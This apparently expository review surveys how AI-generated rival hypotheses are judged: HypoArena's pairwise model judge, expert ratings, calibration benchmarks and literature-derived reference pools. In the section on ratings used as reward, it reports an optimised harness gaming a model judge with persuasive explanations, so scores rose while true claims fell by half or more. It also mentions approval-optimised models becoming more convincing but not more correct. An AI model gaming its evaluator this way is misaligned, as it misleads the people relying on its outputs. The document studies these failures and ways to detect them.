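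A rebuilt record may also be easier to reason from than the one investigators had. In May 2024, the NTSB said in its statement *On the Francis Scott Key Bridge Federal Response* that, according to preliminary information, the blackouts in port were mechanically distinct from those on the voyage. In its final report, it found that the second blackout in port and the second on the voyage had the same cause, the fuel pump. A record based on the final report would probably omit the earlier judgement. Zhong and colleagues say they don't try to recover exactly what investigators knew at the time.

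For accidents, a tester could use an interim document instead. The NTSB's investigative update of June 2024 contains no analysis or probable cause, so the tester would have no conclusion to remove. But limiting the final report's date does not fully protect against contamination, because preliminary findings can be published earlier. More than a year before the final report, the New York newspaper Newsday covered the preliminary findings, including the unexpected tripping of the breakers and the fuel tests that raised no concerns.

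The reference for an accident is designed to differ from the investigators' explanation. Zhong and colleagues prompt GPT-5.4 to identify the agency's probable cause, then write hypotheses at a different level of detail or from a different angle. For the Dali, GPT-5.4 might propose that a fuel pump without a backup led to a second blackout, or that the ship's operator had supervised its crews badly. Both are findings in the NTSB's report, but neither is the initial cause of the blackout.

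### Comparing two lists

HypoArena ranks models through pairwise comparisons. A judge, the language model Seed 2.0 Pro, reads a record and two anonymous sets of hypotheses. It rates the first set much better, better, about equal, worse or much worse, for 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 points respectively.

A model judge may favour a set because of its position, so HypoArena has the judge make each comparison twice, in both orders, and averages the two scores. Suppose the judge rates set A much better (1) when A comes first but worse (0.25) when A comes second. A's score is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, but the comparison counts as inconsistent because the winner changed with the order.

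The Bradley-Terry-Davidson model turns the results into a ranking by giving each system a strength. If A and B have strengths a and b,

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + θ√(ab))

P(tie) = θ√(ab) / (a + b + θ√(ab))

where θ sets how common ties are. With a = 2, b = 1 and θ = 0.5, A wins 54% of the time, B wins 27%, and they tie in the remaining 19%. A program finds the strengths that best fit all the results together, so a win over a strong system counts for more than a win over a weak one. HypoArena reports the strengths as ratings on a scale that starts at 1500.

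The judge applies six criteria. The first three concern each hypothesis, and the last three apply only to sets with more than one:

- contextual grounding: the hypothesis rests on specific facts in the record
- inferential insight: it combines scattered facts into an explanation that isn't obvious
- evidential justification: the evidence supports the claim without overstating it
- breadth: the set covers several directions that the record supports
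- distinctness: the hypotheses don't repeat one another
- analytical utility: they help someone decide what to investigate next

None of these is about which hypothesis is most probable. The judge must also find the weakest hypothesis in each set, and its prompt includes the line "the quality floor matters as much as the ceiling". A generator that offers the best available rival and two poor ones has a strength gap of zero, but it could lose in the arena to a generator that offers three decent rivals.

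### Three models above the reference

The reference competes anonymously against the 15 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (1654), Claude Opus 4.6 (1653) and GPT-5.4 (1631) ranked above the reference (1591). Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a second judge, MiMo v2 Pro, which put six models above it. No other system's rank changed as much between the two judges. The table shows how many of the 15 models ranked above the reference in each domain.

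| Domain | Main judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Social science | 8 | 8 |
| Biomedical science | 5 | 7 |
| Machine learning | 5 | 5 |
| IT operations | 3 | 7 |
| Financial analysis | 3 | 3 |
| Safety investigation | 1 | 3 |

Some of these models led by only a point or two, but the reference did best on accidents and worst in social science under both judges. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a fixed reference is harder to beat in fields with established procedures than in fields where the same facts can be analyzed in many ways.

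The main judge also scored each set on its own, from 1 to 5 on the same criteria. These rubric scores bunched near the top, with 95% to 98% of assessments in the scientific domains at 4 or higher. The reference averaged 4.85, higher than all 15 models. On accidents it scored 4.93, and no model averaged more than 4.71.

Zhong and colleagues prefer the arena because it separates the models more clearly. They calculate that its ratings are spread 430 to 725 times as widely as the rubric scores, but this compares rating points with points on a five-point scale, so the ratio has little meaning. A wider spread also doesn't make a ranking more accurate.

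### Help from intelligence analysis

Zhong and colleagues also let the models use 12 methods, most of them adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts. One is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws a table of hypotheses and evidence, marks each piece of evidence as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis, and ranks first the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. This is meant to stop the analyst from collecting only evidence for a favourite hypothesis.

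On the Dali, the loss of lighting fits every explanation of a blackout, so it doesn't help choose between them. The first blackout on the voyage affected only the low-voltage system, and the generators kept running. That counts against the hypothesis that bad fuel had stopped the generators, but not against a fault in the breaker's wiring.

Each model chose its own sequence of methods. Zhong and colleagues found that the effect on a model's overall rating ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6, and had little relation to how strong the model was without the methods.

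The methods raised the ratings of 12 of the 15 models on accidents, 11 in finance and 10 on outages, but only five in machine learning, four in social science and two in biomedicine. The scientific tasks ask for only one hypothesis, so the methods may help most when a model can submit several. The experiment doesn't show whether Analysis of Competing Hypotheses helps by itself. That method is mainly a way to choose among hypotheses, so it can't make up for a missing one.

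In some of the logs, a model considered several plausible explanations during its analysis but left most of them out of its final set. Zhong and colleagues call this candidate compression. Someone testing a generator of rival hypotheses could check for it by scoring the intermediate list as well as the final one.

### What a win over the reference can mean

A model that beats the reference may have produced a better set of hypotheses, or only one that judges prefer. The model hasn't beaten the investigators, because GPT-5.4 wrote the reference and, for accidents, was told to move away from the investigators' conclusion.

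One comparison favours the second explanation. GPT-5.4 also competed as an ordinary model that saw only the record. In five of the six domains, the main judge rated the hypotheses it wrote this way above the reference hypotheses, which GPT-5.4 had written with access to the finished document. If the judge rewarded closeness to what the scientists or investigators had found, the reference hypotheses should have had an advantage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-5.4 as a competitor could propose any hypothesis the record suggested, while the reference hypotheses had to stay close to a paper's claim or avoid an agency's. A paper's claim also may not have been the strongest hypothesis on the earlier evidence.

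The rubric scores support the same conclusion. The same judge ranked the reference first when it scored sets separately and fourth when it compared them, so something besides the six criteria must affect at least one of these methods. That could be the amount of detail, or the arena prompt's preference for a few well-supported hypotheses. The revised version of *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which uses HypoArena to compare reasoning methods, reduces each answer to its core hypothesis before judging, because the methods differ greatly in how much detail they produce. Doing the same to the models' hypotheses and the reference before comparing them would show how much of the models' lead comes from detail.

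Expert judgements support the ranking of the models, but they don't settle this question. Experts made 1,500 pairwise comparisons in biomedicine, finance and social science. Zhong and colleagues compared the experts' ranking with the judge's using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.90 overall, or agreement on 95% of pairs. It was 0.97 in finance and 0.85 in social science but only 0.53 in biomedicine, or agreement on about 77% of pairs. Zhong and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the low figure.

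The experts didn't rank the reference, so their ranking can't show whether they would also have preferred the models to it. Their sample may not represent the benchmark well. In the finance comparisons, both the experts and the judge ranked Qwen 3.6 Max second and DeepSeek V4 Pro last among 16 models. On the full set of finance cases, the judge ranked Qwen eighth and DeepSeek sixth among 15.

The two model judges produced similar rankings but gave the same verdict in only 66% of individual comparisons. The Decoder's *SciArena lets scientists compare LLMs on real research questions* reports that on a platform where researchers compare models' answers, even the best model judges agreed with people about 65% of the time. Averaging over hundreds of cases reduces this noise, but that doesn't help a researcher who wants to know which of two lists is better for one accident.

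### Scoring the official cause

Zhong and colleagues deliberately avoid a single correct answer. They argue that the same facts often support several reasonable lines of inquiry, so scoring against one reference would undervalue good hypotheses that the source document did not contain. These are good reasons not to rely on recall alone, but recall could still be reported alongside the ratings. Neither the paper nor its appendices report how often a model's set of hypotheses included the official cause of an accident.

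The official causes are easy to obtain. NTSB reports state a probable cause, and the CSB has a duty to report the cause or probable cause of serious chemical accidents, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). Only the probable cause should count as the target, because a generator that suggested a design weakness for every industrial accident would often name a contributing factor instead. For example, *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Investigation Report on the 2023 Explosion* gives the probable cause of an explosion at a Dow plant in Louisiana as metal debris that punctured a rupture disc. It says separately that the design of the pressure relief system made the explosion worse.

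Recall would help show what a win in the arena means. Suppose that in 40 accident cases model A lists the official cause and model B doesn't, and the judge prefers A's set in 30 of them. Whether this shows that the judge rewards finding the cause depends on how often A wins the other cases, where both models or neither list it. If A wins only half of those, finding the cause probably did help it to win. If A also wins about 75% of them, finding the cause made no difference, and the judge is responding to something else.

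The reference couldn't be used in this comparison, because its instructions steer it away from the official cause. A comparison with human investigators would need the hypotheses they considered, and final reports sometimes list some of these. The NTSB's report on the Dali rules out several factors, including fuel quality, the crew's qualifications, and drugs or alcohol. A tester could also count how often a generator proposes a hypothesis that the record already contradicts. For the Dali, contaminated fuel would be a strawman rival if the record included the clean fuel tests.

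## Whether plausibility ratings track the truth

HypoArena's model judge ranked the competing systems much as human experts did in two of three fields, but this agreement is reassuring only if the experts' ratings are accurate. Testers usually rely on expert ratings when they have no planted rule, pathology report or official cause to check against. The experts score each generated rival for plausibility without knowing its source. A few studies have compared such scores, from people and from models, with what later turned out to be true.

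### Choosing raters and blinding them

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how much care the design takes, though it studied ideas for research projects rather than explanations. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews of the ideas.

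Raters may recognise machine-written text by its style, so a language model rewrote all the ideas in one style. Si checked that the human ideas kept their content. In a small trial, experts distinguished AI ideas from human ones with 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Nobody reviewed their own idea or one from their own institution.

Someone testing a generator of rival hypotheses could copy these precautions and also include the favoured hypothesis, unlabelled, among the rivals to see how close their ratings come to its rating. The raters should have the evidence but not the answer, unlike the specialists who rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses.

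Raters should score how probable each rival is on the evidence, not how good it is. Si and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, plus an overall score. The overall score correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

The reviewers barely agreed, even with detailed instructions. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas. The other half's scores put those ideas on the same side 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to a 2024 machine learning conference, which reviewers can judge by their results.

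More raters would help. If a share r of the variation in one rater's scores reflects differences that all raters see, the share for the average of k raters is

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.2, the reliability of the average rating is 0.43 for three raters and 0.71 for ten. But averaging reduces only the errors on which raters differ. If every expert in a field underrates the same rival, the average of ten ratings will be more consistent but still too low.

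### Scores, comparisons and probabilities

Scores from 1 to 10 are easy to collect, but one rater's 7 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the same rater sees both rivals. But it only ranks them, so a strawman can still win if the other rival is weaker.

Models also seemed to do better at comparing than at scoring. Si and colleagues found that language models predicted conference papers' review scores poorly, but that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted paper from a pair 71.4% of the time. The same method agreed with the human reviewers only 53.3% of the time on the research ideas, which came without results, and four other model judges agreed with the reviewers between 43.3% and 51.7% of the time.

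The strength gap requires probabilities, which a badly worded question can distort. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* at first asked a panel of models how likely an effect was to be higher under some condition, then treated the remainder as the probability that it was lower. But the remainder included the possibility of no effect, to which the models later gave a probability of 47% to 70% on average. The mistake produced a spurious result that passed three rounds of preregistered tests. A tester would make the same mistake by asking how probable the favoured hypothesis is and assigning the remaining probability to the rival, because both hypotheses may be false.

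### Asking the rival's own supporters

Experts who accept the favoured hypothesis may know its rivals only in weak versions. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test to address a similar problem in politics. Someone taking the test tries to state an opposing view so well that people who hold it can't tell them from a real supporter.

To adapt the test, the tester collects statements of a rival theory by its supporters, adds one from the generator, and rewrites them all in the same style. Supporters of the theory then guess which statement was generated and say whether they would defend each one. With five real statements and one generated one, random guessing would be right a sixth of the time. Whether supporters would defend the generated statement matters more than whether they can identify it, because a model may imitate a school's vocabulary while getting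 its argument wrong.

For example, if a generator had proposed in 1930 that tidal forces drove continental drift, Arthur Holmes could have told it that convection currents by then made a stronger case.

A theory's supporters are good judges of whether a statement is the best version of it, but poor judges of how probable it is. A tester could therefore have supporters check the wording and ask people without a stake in the dispute to estimate the theory's probability. The method needs a theory that already has supporters, so it can't assess a rival that nobody has proposed before.

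### Ratings before and after the experiments

In 2024, reviewers rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, 5.64 against 4.84 on average. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether such ratings predict how well an idea works. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea on a topic they had chosen, without saying whether a person or an AI had written it. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from AI. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the source, wrote 181 reviews of the results.

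| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas dropped significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four, although these final differences could be due to chance when each idea counts once.

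Some of the drop is probably regression to the mean. The 24 AI ideas averaged 6.0 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the 2024 study, while the 19 human ideas averaged 4.8, compared with 5.1 for all the human ideas. If those differences were luck in the first round of ratings, they would account for 0.7 to 0.8 points of the 1.83-point difference between the two drops, leaving more than a point unexplained.

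The ratings also didn't predict which ideas within each group would turn out better. The correlation between an idea's effectiveness scores before and after the experiments was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For AI ideas' excitement scores, the correlation was −0.32. With only 24 ideas, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. Inconsistency among raters also weakens the measured correlations. But a tester couldn't use ratings like these to choose the best idea from a list.

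The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. Before the experiments, some reviewers scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. Afterwards they could see the results, along with missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One AI idea had impressed reviewers partly because it included an assessment of the output by native speakers. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Six AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, but excluding those ideas doesn't change the main result.

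Research ideas are an imperfect stand-in for rival explanations. The ideas in this study proposed new ways to prompt a language model, and reviewers had to guess whether each would work. A rival explanation concerns evidence that already exists, so a rater can check it against that evidence immediately. Expert ratings of rivals could therefore be more accurate than the ratings of these ideas. A rival can also be well supported by the available evidence and still prove false, and a high rating would not be a mistake in that case. The study's final scores are also ratings, though of finished experiments.

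Reviewers noticed weaknesses once someone had worked through the details. The same probably applies to rival hypotheses, so raters should see a rival's specific predictions, not just a one-sentence summary.

### Judging hypotheses by evidence

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports, citing earlier work, that model judges vary substantially between tasks and need to be checked against human annotations. Checking them against experimental results is better where possible.

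*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a biology benchmark that tests whether models' plausibility ratings track the truth. A model is given a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments, for example with similar drugs or other cells. It then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from a direct experiment whose result the model doesn't see. Two other sets of hypotheses concern genes that cancer cells need to survive and links between genetic variants and traits. Each set has 2,000 test cases, and the hypothesis is true in half of them.

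The benchmark reports a Brier score and an AUC. The Brier score is the average of (p − t)², where p is the stated probability and t is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The AUC measures only the ranking, as the share of pairs of one true and one false hypothesis in which the true one gets the higher probability, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

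Claude Opus 5 (AUC 0.752) and GPT-5.6 Sol (AUC 0.737) both ranked hypotheses clearly better than chance, but neither had a Brier score significantly better than 0.25. A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score if its probabilities are too low, as the frontier models' were on average. For example, a model that gives every true hypothesis 0.3 and every false one 0.1 ranks them perfectly, but its Brier score is (0.49 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.25. Such a model could pick the strongest rival from a list, but the strength gaps calculated from its probabilities would be wrong.

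Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to minimise the Brier score or a similar penalty. The best trained version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.820. Telling the models that half the hypotheses were true was simpler than training, but it improved the probabilities only modestly and made the rankings worse.

Better probabilities can also help choose experiments. Igoe and colleagues used the trained model to calculate the expected information gain of each available experiment. The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 when they asked a model to choose. This comparison is biased towards their method, because a version of the trained model also measured the gain. When measured by the belief in the correct answer as results came in, the method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.

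EDB-Bio gives every model tidy summaries of the evidence and uses equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, but real rivals don't come with such summaries or an even split between true and false. Models also estimate the probability of only one stated hypothesis, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can compare several explanations of the same result.

### Measuring likelihood instead of asking

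A tester with access to a model's internal numbers can use them to score plausibility instead of asking the model for a rating. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, scored each hypothesis by how improbable its wording was under the model, with a lower score counting as more plausible. Luo and colleagues used this measure on dated events, but Rajwal and colleagues average over tokens instead of bytes and give the model the background and research question first. A second version uses each token's logit, the raw output that the model converts into a probability.

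The test used 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, each model was given the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, including the paper's own. Guessing would put the paper's hypothesis first 6.25% of the time. Seven open models averaged 33.1% with the surprise score and 32.8% with raw logits. When Rajwal and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to rank the hypotheses, it scored 16.6%. The highest result was 53.1%, from a Llama model with only a billion parameters, but this was the best of 14 combinations of model and score.

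Rajwal and colleagues conclude that likelihood is a better signal of scientific correctness than a prompted ranking, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Experts wrote the papers' hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives may have been less fluent. It would be less surprising if the smallest model was sensitive to wording than if it understood the science best. Under the raw-logit score, all seven models agreed on the paper's hypothesis for only three papers, so they may have been responding to different cues.

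The comparison with GPT-5 is also weak. Rajwal and colleagues tried one prompt, which told the model to rank all 16 hypotheses but return only five. They report that GPT-5 placed a paper's own hypothesis above an alternative in 37.4% of pairs, which is worse than chance. But they counted the paper's hypothesis as last whenever it was not in the top five. If those hypotheses were spread evenly over positions 6 to 16, the figure would be about 57%.

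A tester could check for the influence of wording by scoring each hypothesis twice, once with the background and question and once without. If the paper's hypothesis has the lowest surprise score even without them, the score is measuring style. The difference between the two scores would be a better measure of how well a hypothesis fits the background. Even then, a published hypothesis isn't necessarily true, and an unfamiliar one may have a high surprise score for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

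### Claims that a table can settle

The NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench study avoids both problems, because a program can compute whether each hypothesis is true. NAS-Bench-201 records the accuracy of a family of small neural networks on three image datasets. Each hypothesis about these networks is a claim that changing one part of a network has a larger, or smaller, effect on accuracy when another part has a certain setting. The claim counts as true if the difference is in the stated direction and at least 2 percentage points on all three datasets. Only 198 of the 1,740 possible claims are true. HPOBench records the results of different training settings for a simple network, and 41 of its 296 claims are true.

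Four models rated the plausibility of the possible claims without access to the tables. GPT-6 Astra's ratings had an AUC of 0.91 on NAS-Bench-201 and 0.95 on HPOBench, and Claude Opus 5.5's had 0.88 and 0.93. The smaller Claude models scored between 0.67 and 0.72. The best models' ratings track the truth closely on these two benchmarks, but both benchmarks have been public for years, so the results or papers about them may have been in the models' training data.

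Whether a claim is scored as true can depend heavily on the threshold. After calibration, the panel gave a 97% probability to the claim that a certain convolution helps less when one of the network's inputs is missing. The claim was scored as false because the effect on one dataset fell 0.07 points short of the threshold, although the panel was hardly wrong about how the networks behave.

### When the rating becomes the reward

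A judge that rates ordinary hypotheses accurately may become unreliable once a generator is rewarded for getting high ratings from it. The generator learns whatever raises the rating, and persuading the judge may be easier than finding a stronger rival hypothesis.

The same study tested this by optimising a harness (the prompts and workflow around a model) for ratings from Claude Opus 5.5, which scored novelty and quality separately from 1 to 10. Another copy of Opus read the scored runs and proposed three changes in each of three rounds. The table compares claims from the resulting harness with claims from a single plain request.

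| Benchmark and generator | Judge's score, plain | Judge's score, optimised | True claims, plain | True claims, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus 5.5 | 8.25 | 8.88 | 87% | 28% |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 8.04 | 8.63 | 69% | 26% |
| HPOBench, Sonnet 5.5 | 8.12 | 9.17 | 82% | 43% |
| HPOBench, Opus 5.5 | 8.17 | 9.96 | 90% | 42% |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 | 8.63 | 89% | 35% |

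Before any optimisation, the judge's quality rating correlated at 0.53 with the number of true claims, so a tester who validated the judge then would have found it reasonably good. After optimisation, the judge's scores had risen by between a few tenths of a point and almost two points, while the share of true claims had fallen by half or more in most cases.

Rewarding novelty caused much of the drop in accuracy. The optimised instructions banned two kinds of claim because experts would find them obvious, and those kinds are true most often. A judge that rated only plausibility might have lowered accuracy less. But on HPOBench, even among claims of the same kind, only 35% to 43% of those from the optimised harness were true, compared with 80% to 96% of those from plain requests. This result comes from one harness and one run of the optimiser, so it shows that the drop can happen but can't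 tell us how often.

There is also some evidence that the judge was persuaded by the sentence accompanying each claim, which explained why the claim should hold. On HPOBench, the judge preferred Sonnet's optimised claims by 1.42 points with these explanations and by only 0.21 without them. For Opus, the figures were 1.92 and 0.71. For GPT-6 Astra on NAS-Bench-201, removing the explanations increased the preference, so they weren't always the reason for it.

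A second judge would have caught some of the problem. GPT-6 Astra's total scores for the optimised claims were at most 0.33 points higher than for the plain ones, because it rated them more novel but lower in quality. Training against several judges should therefore be harder to exploit than training against one, but it can't correct an error that all the judges share. Human raters can be misled too, as the study cites earlier work in which optimising for human approval made models more convincing without making them more correct.

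Judges may also favour text from their own model family, and Rajwal and colleagues cite research on this self-preference. The NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench scores show no clear sign of it. Opus rated its own plain claims 0.21 points above GPT-6 Astra's on one benchmark and 0.16 below them on the other. But the claims followed a rigid format, which left little room for a recognisable style. For rivals in ordinary prose, the tester could have models A and B each judge both models' rivals and calculate

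own-output advantage = [A's score for A − A's score for B] − [B's score for A − B's score for B]

If A rates its own rivals 8 and B's rivals 6, while B rates both sets 7, the advantage is 2 points. That would be a reason to use a judge from a third family, although it doesn't show which of the two judges is biased.

### Mixing in rivals of known truth

A tester can monitor a judge during training by giving the generator some problems whose answers a program or a later experiment can supply, without revealing which problems these are. The judge, human or model, rates the rivals generated for these problems along with the rest, and the tester calculates the AUC to measure how well the ratings separate true rivals from false ones.

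Suppose that, early in training, three true rivals receive ratings of 8, 7 and 5, and four false ones receive 7, 4, 3 and 2. The true rival has the higher rating in 10 of the 12 true-false pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 10.5/12, or 0.88. Later in training, the true rivals' ratings are the same, but the false ones receive 8, 7, 6 and 5. The AUC has fallen to 0.54, even though the rise in the average rating from 5.1 to 6.6 looks like progress. The generator has learned to write false rivals that the judge can no longer tell from true ones.

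The tester needs new rivals from the current generator at each check, because a fixed set of old examples would keep giving an AUC of 0.88 while the generator learned tricks that the set doesn't contain. The sample must also be much larger than seven. With 50 true and 50 false rivals, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05.

A perfect judge wouldn't reach an AUC of 1, because some strong rivals are false. Suppose the evidence gives half the rivals a probability of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A judge that states these probabilities has an AUC of 0.80. A higher figure on the same evidence would suggest luck or leaked answers. It is therefore better to compare the ratings with each rival's posterior than with the truth when the tester can calculate the posteriors, as with planted rules.

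The check assumes that a judge who does well on the known cases also does well on the others, which may not hold across fields. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two of their three areas of biology and tested it on the third, its probabilities remained realistic overall, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not carry over. The known cases should therefore come from the same field as the rivals the judge will rate.

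## Rivals taken from the literature, and rivals nobody has listed

Judges can rate only the rivals they are shown. To find out whether a generator has left out a stronger one, a tester needs a reference pool of rivals, and for most scientific questions the obvious source is the published literature.

A review article is a good place to start because it often lists the explanations that a field takes seriously. The tester then reads the cited papers for the wording of each explanation, its date, and the main evidence for and against it. Newer papers may add rivals that the review missed. The tester merges explanations that make the same claim and removes any published after the cut-off date. This is slow even for one question, so benchmarks with hundreds of questions use language models for the reading.

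### ResearchBench

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,386 papers published from 2024 onward in 12 disciplines, from cell biology to law. From each paper, a language model extracted the research question, a survey of earlier work, the main hypothesis, and the "inspirations", which are cited papers whose ideas went into the hypothesis. For backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, the earlier work would be multi-layer logistic regression and the inspiration the chain rule from calculus.

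Five doctoral students checked the results for 62 papers. They found major errors in five, two of them in the hypothesis, and minor errors in the research questions of six others. All five students worked in physics, chemistry, materials science or astronomy, so the check provides little evidence about results in law or business.

A paper usually has only one main hypothesis, so Liu, Yang and colleagues had a model write 15 competitors for each. Ten combine the research question with only some of the true inspirations, and five use the most tempting wrong ones. The model under test compares the published hypothesis with each competitor in both orders. The table shows how often it preferred the published hypothesis, and how its two answers for each pair compared.

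| Model | Preferred the published hypothesis | Right in both orders | Answer changed with the order | Wrong in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.6% | 77.7% | 19.2% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.0% | 76.4% | 21.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 27.0% | 61.5% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7% | 5.8% | 91.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.1% | 8.2% | 39.2% | 52.7% |

The first column should equal the second plus half of the third, but it is slightly off, presumably because the last three columns come from a sample of the pairs.

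Llama 3.1 8B mostly chose whichever hypothesis came first. The larger Llama model preferred the competitor in both orders for more than half of the pairs. This could be poor judgement, but nobody checked that the competitors were worse. Liu, Yang and colleagues examined 100 ranking errors and found that both hypotheses were reasonable in 11 of them. Most of the competitors also lack an ingredient of the published hypothesis, so a model can do well by choosing the more complete one. Claude's 81.6% therefore shows that it could usually tell a published idea from a weakened version of it, but not that it could rank strong rivals.

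In another task, the models write a hypothesis from the research question and the correct inspirations. A judge scores it from 0 to 5 on how well it covers the published hypothesis's key points. Qwen Plus, the best of ten models, averaged 57.5% of the maximum score.

Current models have probably read many of the benchmark's papers, but the extraction is automatic, so a tester can rerun it on later ones.

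### Published conclusions and their critics

Many of ResearchBench's hypotheses propose new methods, and competing methods are not rival explanations. Testing a rival generator requires cases in which one person held a view and another proposed an alternative. *Sparks of Science* (O'Neill, Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) provides about 5,500 pairs from computer science papers that come closer to this. Each pair contains a conventional assumption and the source paper's counterproposal, along with the insight that led from one to the other. A tester could give a generator the assumption and check whether it finds the counterproposal. But researchers arguing against the assumption wrote the description of it, so the hypothesis the generator is asked to challenge may itself be a strawman.

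Huck and Sandler (1979), in *Rival Hypotheses*, collected studies whose conclusions they doubted and asked readers to find another explanation. In one study, a grocery store in a small Illinois town advertised 28 items in the local newspaper for four days. On the fifth day, the clerk asked every woman who was buying an advertised item whether she had read the advertisement. Of 142 women, 99 had and 43 hadn't, and the researchers concluded that reading the advertisement seemed to increase purchases. But all 142 were buyers, so readers and non-readers bought at the same rate, 100%. A strong rival is that about 70% of the town's shoppers read the newspaper and the advertisement had no effect on what they bought.

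Other cases depend on who provided the data. In a course for parents of badly behaved children, the reported improvement in the children came from the parents' own ratings, and only 180 of the 277 who enrolled finished the course. In a trial of behaviour therapy, the treated families got 118 minutes of telephone contact with therapists, while the comparison families got 57.

These cases would work well for testing a rival generator, because each includes a real finding, the favoured explanation and room for a better one. Their main weakness is contamination, since university courses have posted problems from the book online. Most of the rivals are flaws in study design of the kind Campbell and Stanley listed, so a generator could also do well by working through a checklist. Every case has a flaw, so the tester should mix in some sound studies.

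*Counter-Hypothesis Generation*, by Abdolmaleki, Maladry and colleagues (2026), has a newer and less ambitious test set. They change the information about a situation and ask a model for a hypothesis that fits the new version. Three of them, Abdolmaleki, Hoste and Lefever, had studied a simpler form of the problem in *Enhancing Update Statement Generation by Modeling Hypothesis Probability in Defeasible NLI*. In their example, a man is on a boat, so he may be sailing, but this becomes less likely if the boat has a motor. A counter-hypothesis might be that he is fishing.

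One human expert annotated the test set, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 supplied further counter-hypotheses. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that even advanced reasoning models had notable limitations. A generator that keeps the sailing hypothesis after being told about the motor is unlikely to find strong rivals in science. Success on the task would be less informative than failure, because the task changes the evidence, whereas a scientific rival has to explain the same evidence as the favoured hypothesis.

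### When two hypotheses are the same

Every score against a pool depends on how generated rivals are matched to those in the pool, and there is no agreed rule for this. *More of the same?* (2026), a study of whether scientific papers are losing originality, uses a strict rule. One model reduces each passage to a statement of at most 20 words, and another classifies pairs of statements as same, similar, different or uncertain. "Same" requires nearly equivalent central claims, and a shared subject isn't enough even for "similar". The rule would suit rival hypotheses, but the short summaries might not. "Continents move slowly over the Earth" would summarise both Wegener's theory and Holmes's, although they explain the movement by different causes.

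Models apply such rules fairly well when the statements are short. In *Peerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether two claims from peer reviews expressed the same proposition and agreed with a human on 89.3% of 150 pairs. Agreement was 94% for claims extracted by one model and 84% for claims extracted by another, which tended to write long claims. Models may do less well on rival hypotheses that include a mechanism and several predictions, because these are even longer.

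An agreement rate also depends on how the tester picks the pairs. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports that its judge considered the two research ideas the same in fewer than one in a thousand pairs. A matcher that always answered "different" would agree with that judge on more than 99.9% of random pairs. A useful check therefore needs a sample with many pairs that are similar but different, such as one hypothesis that proposes a narrow land bridge and another that proposes a wide one.

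Changing the matcher can change the score more than changing the generator does. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a model judged whether an error described in free text was the same as one marked in the original. The first matcher accepted 96% of the pairs in one condition and 91% in another. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same pairs and prompt, accepted 75% and 72%. The gap between the conditions hardly changed, so scores from a lenient matcher might still be good enough to compare two generators that write in a similar way, but they would not support a claim that one of them has a recall of 90%.

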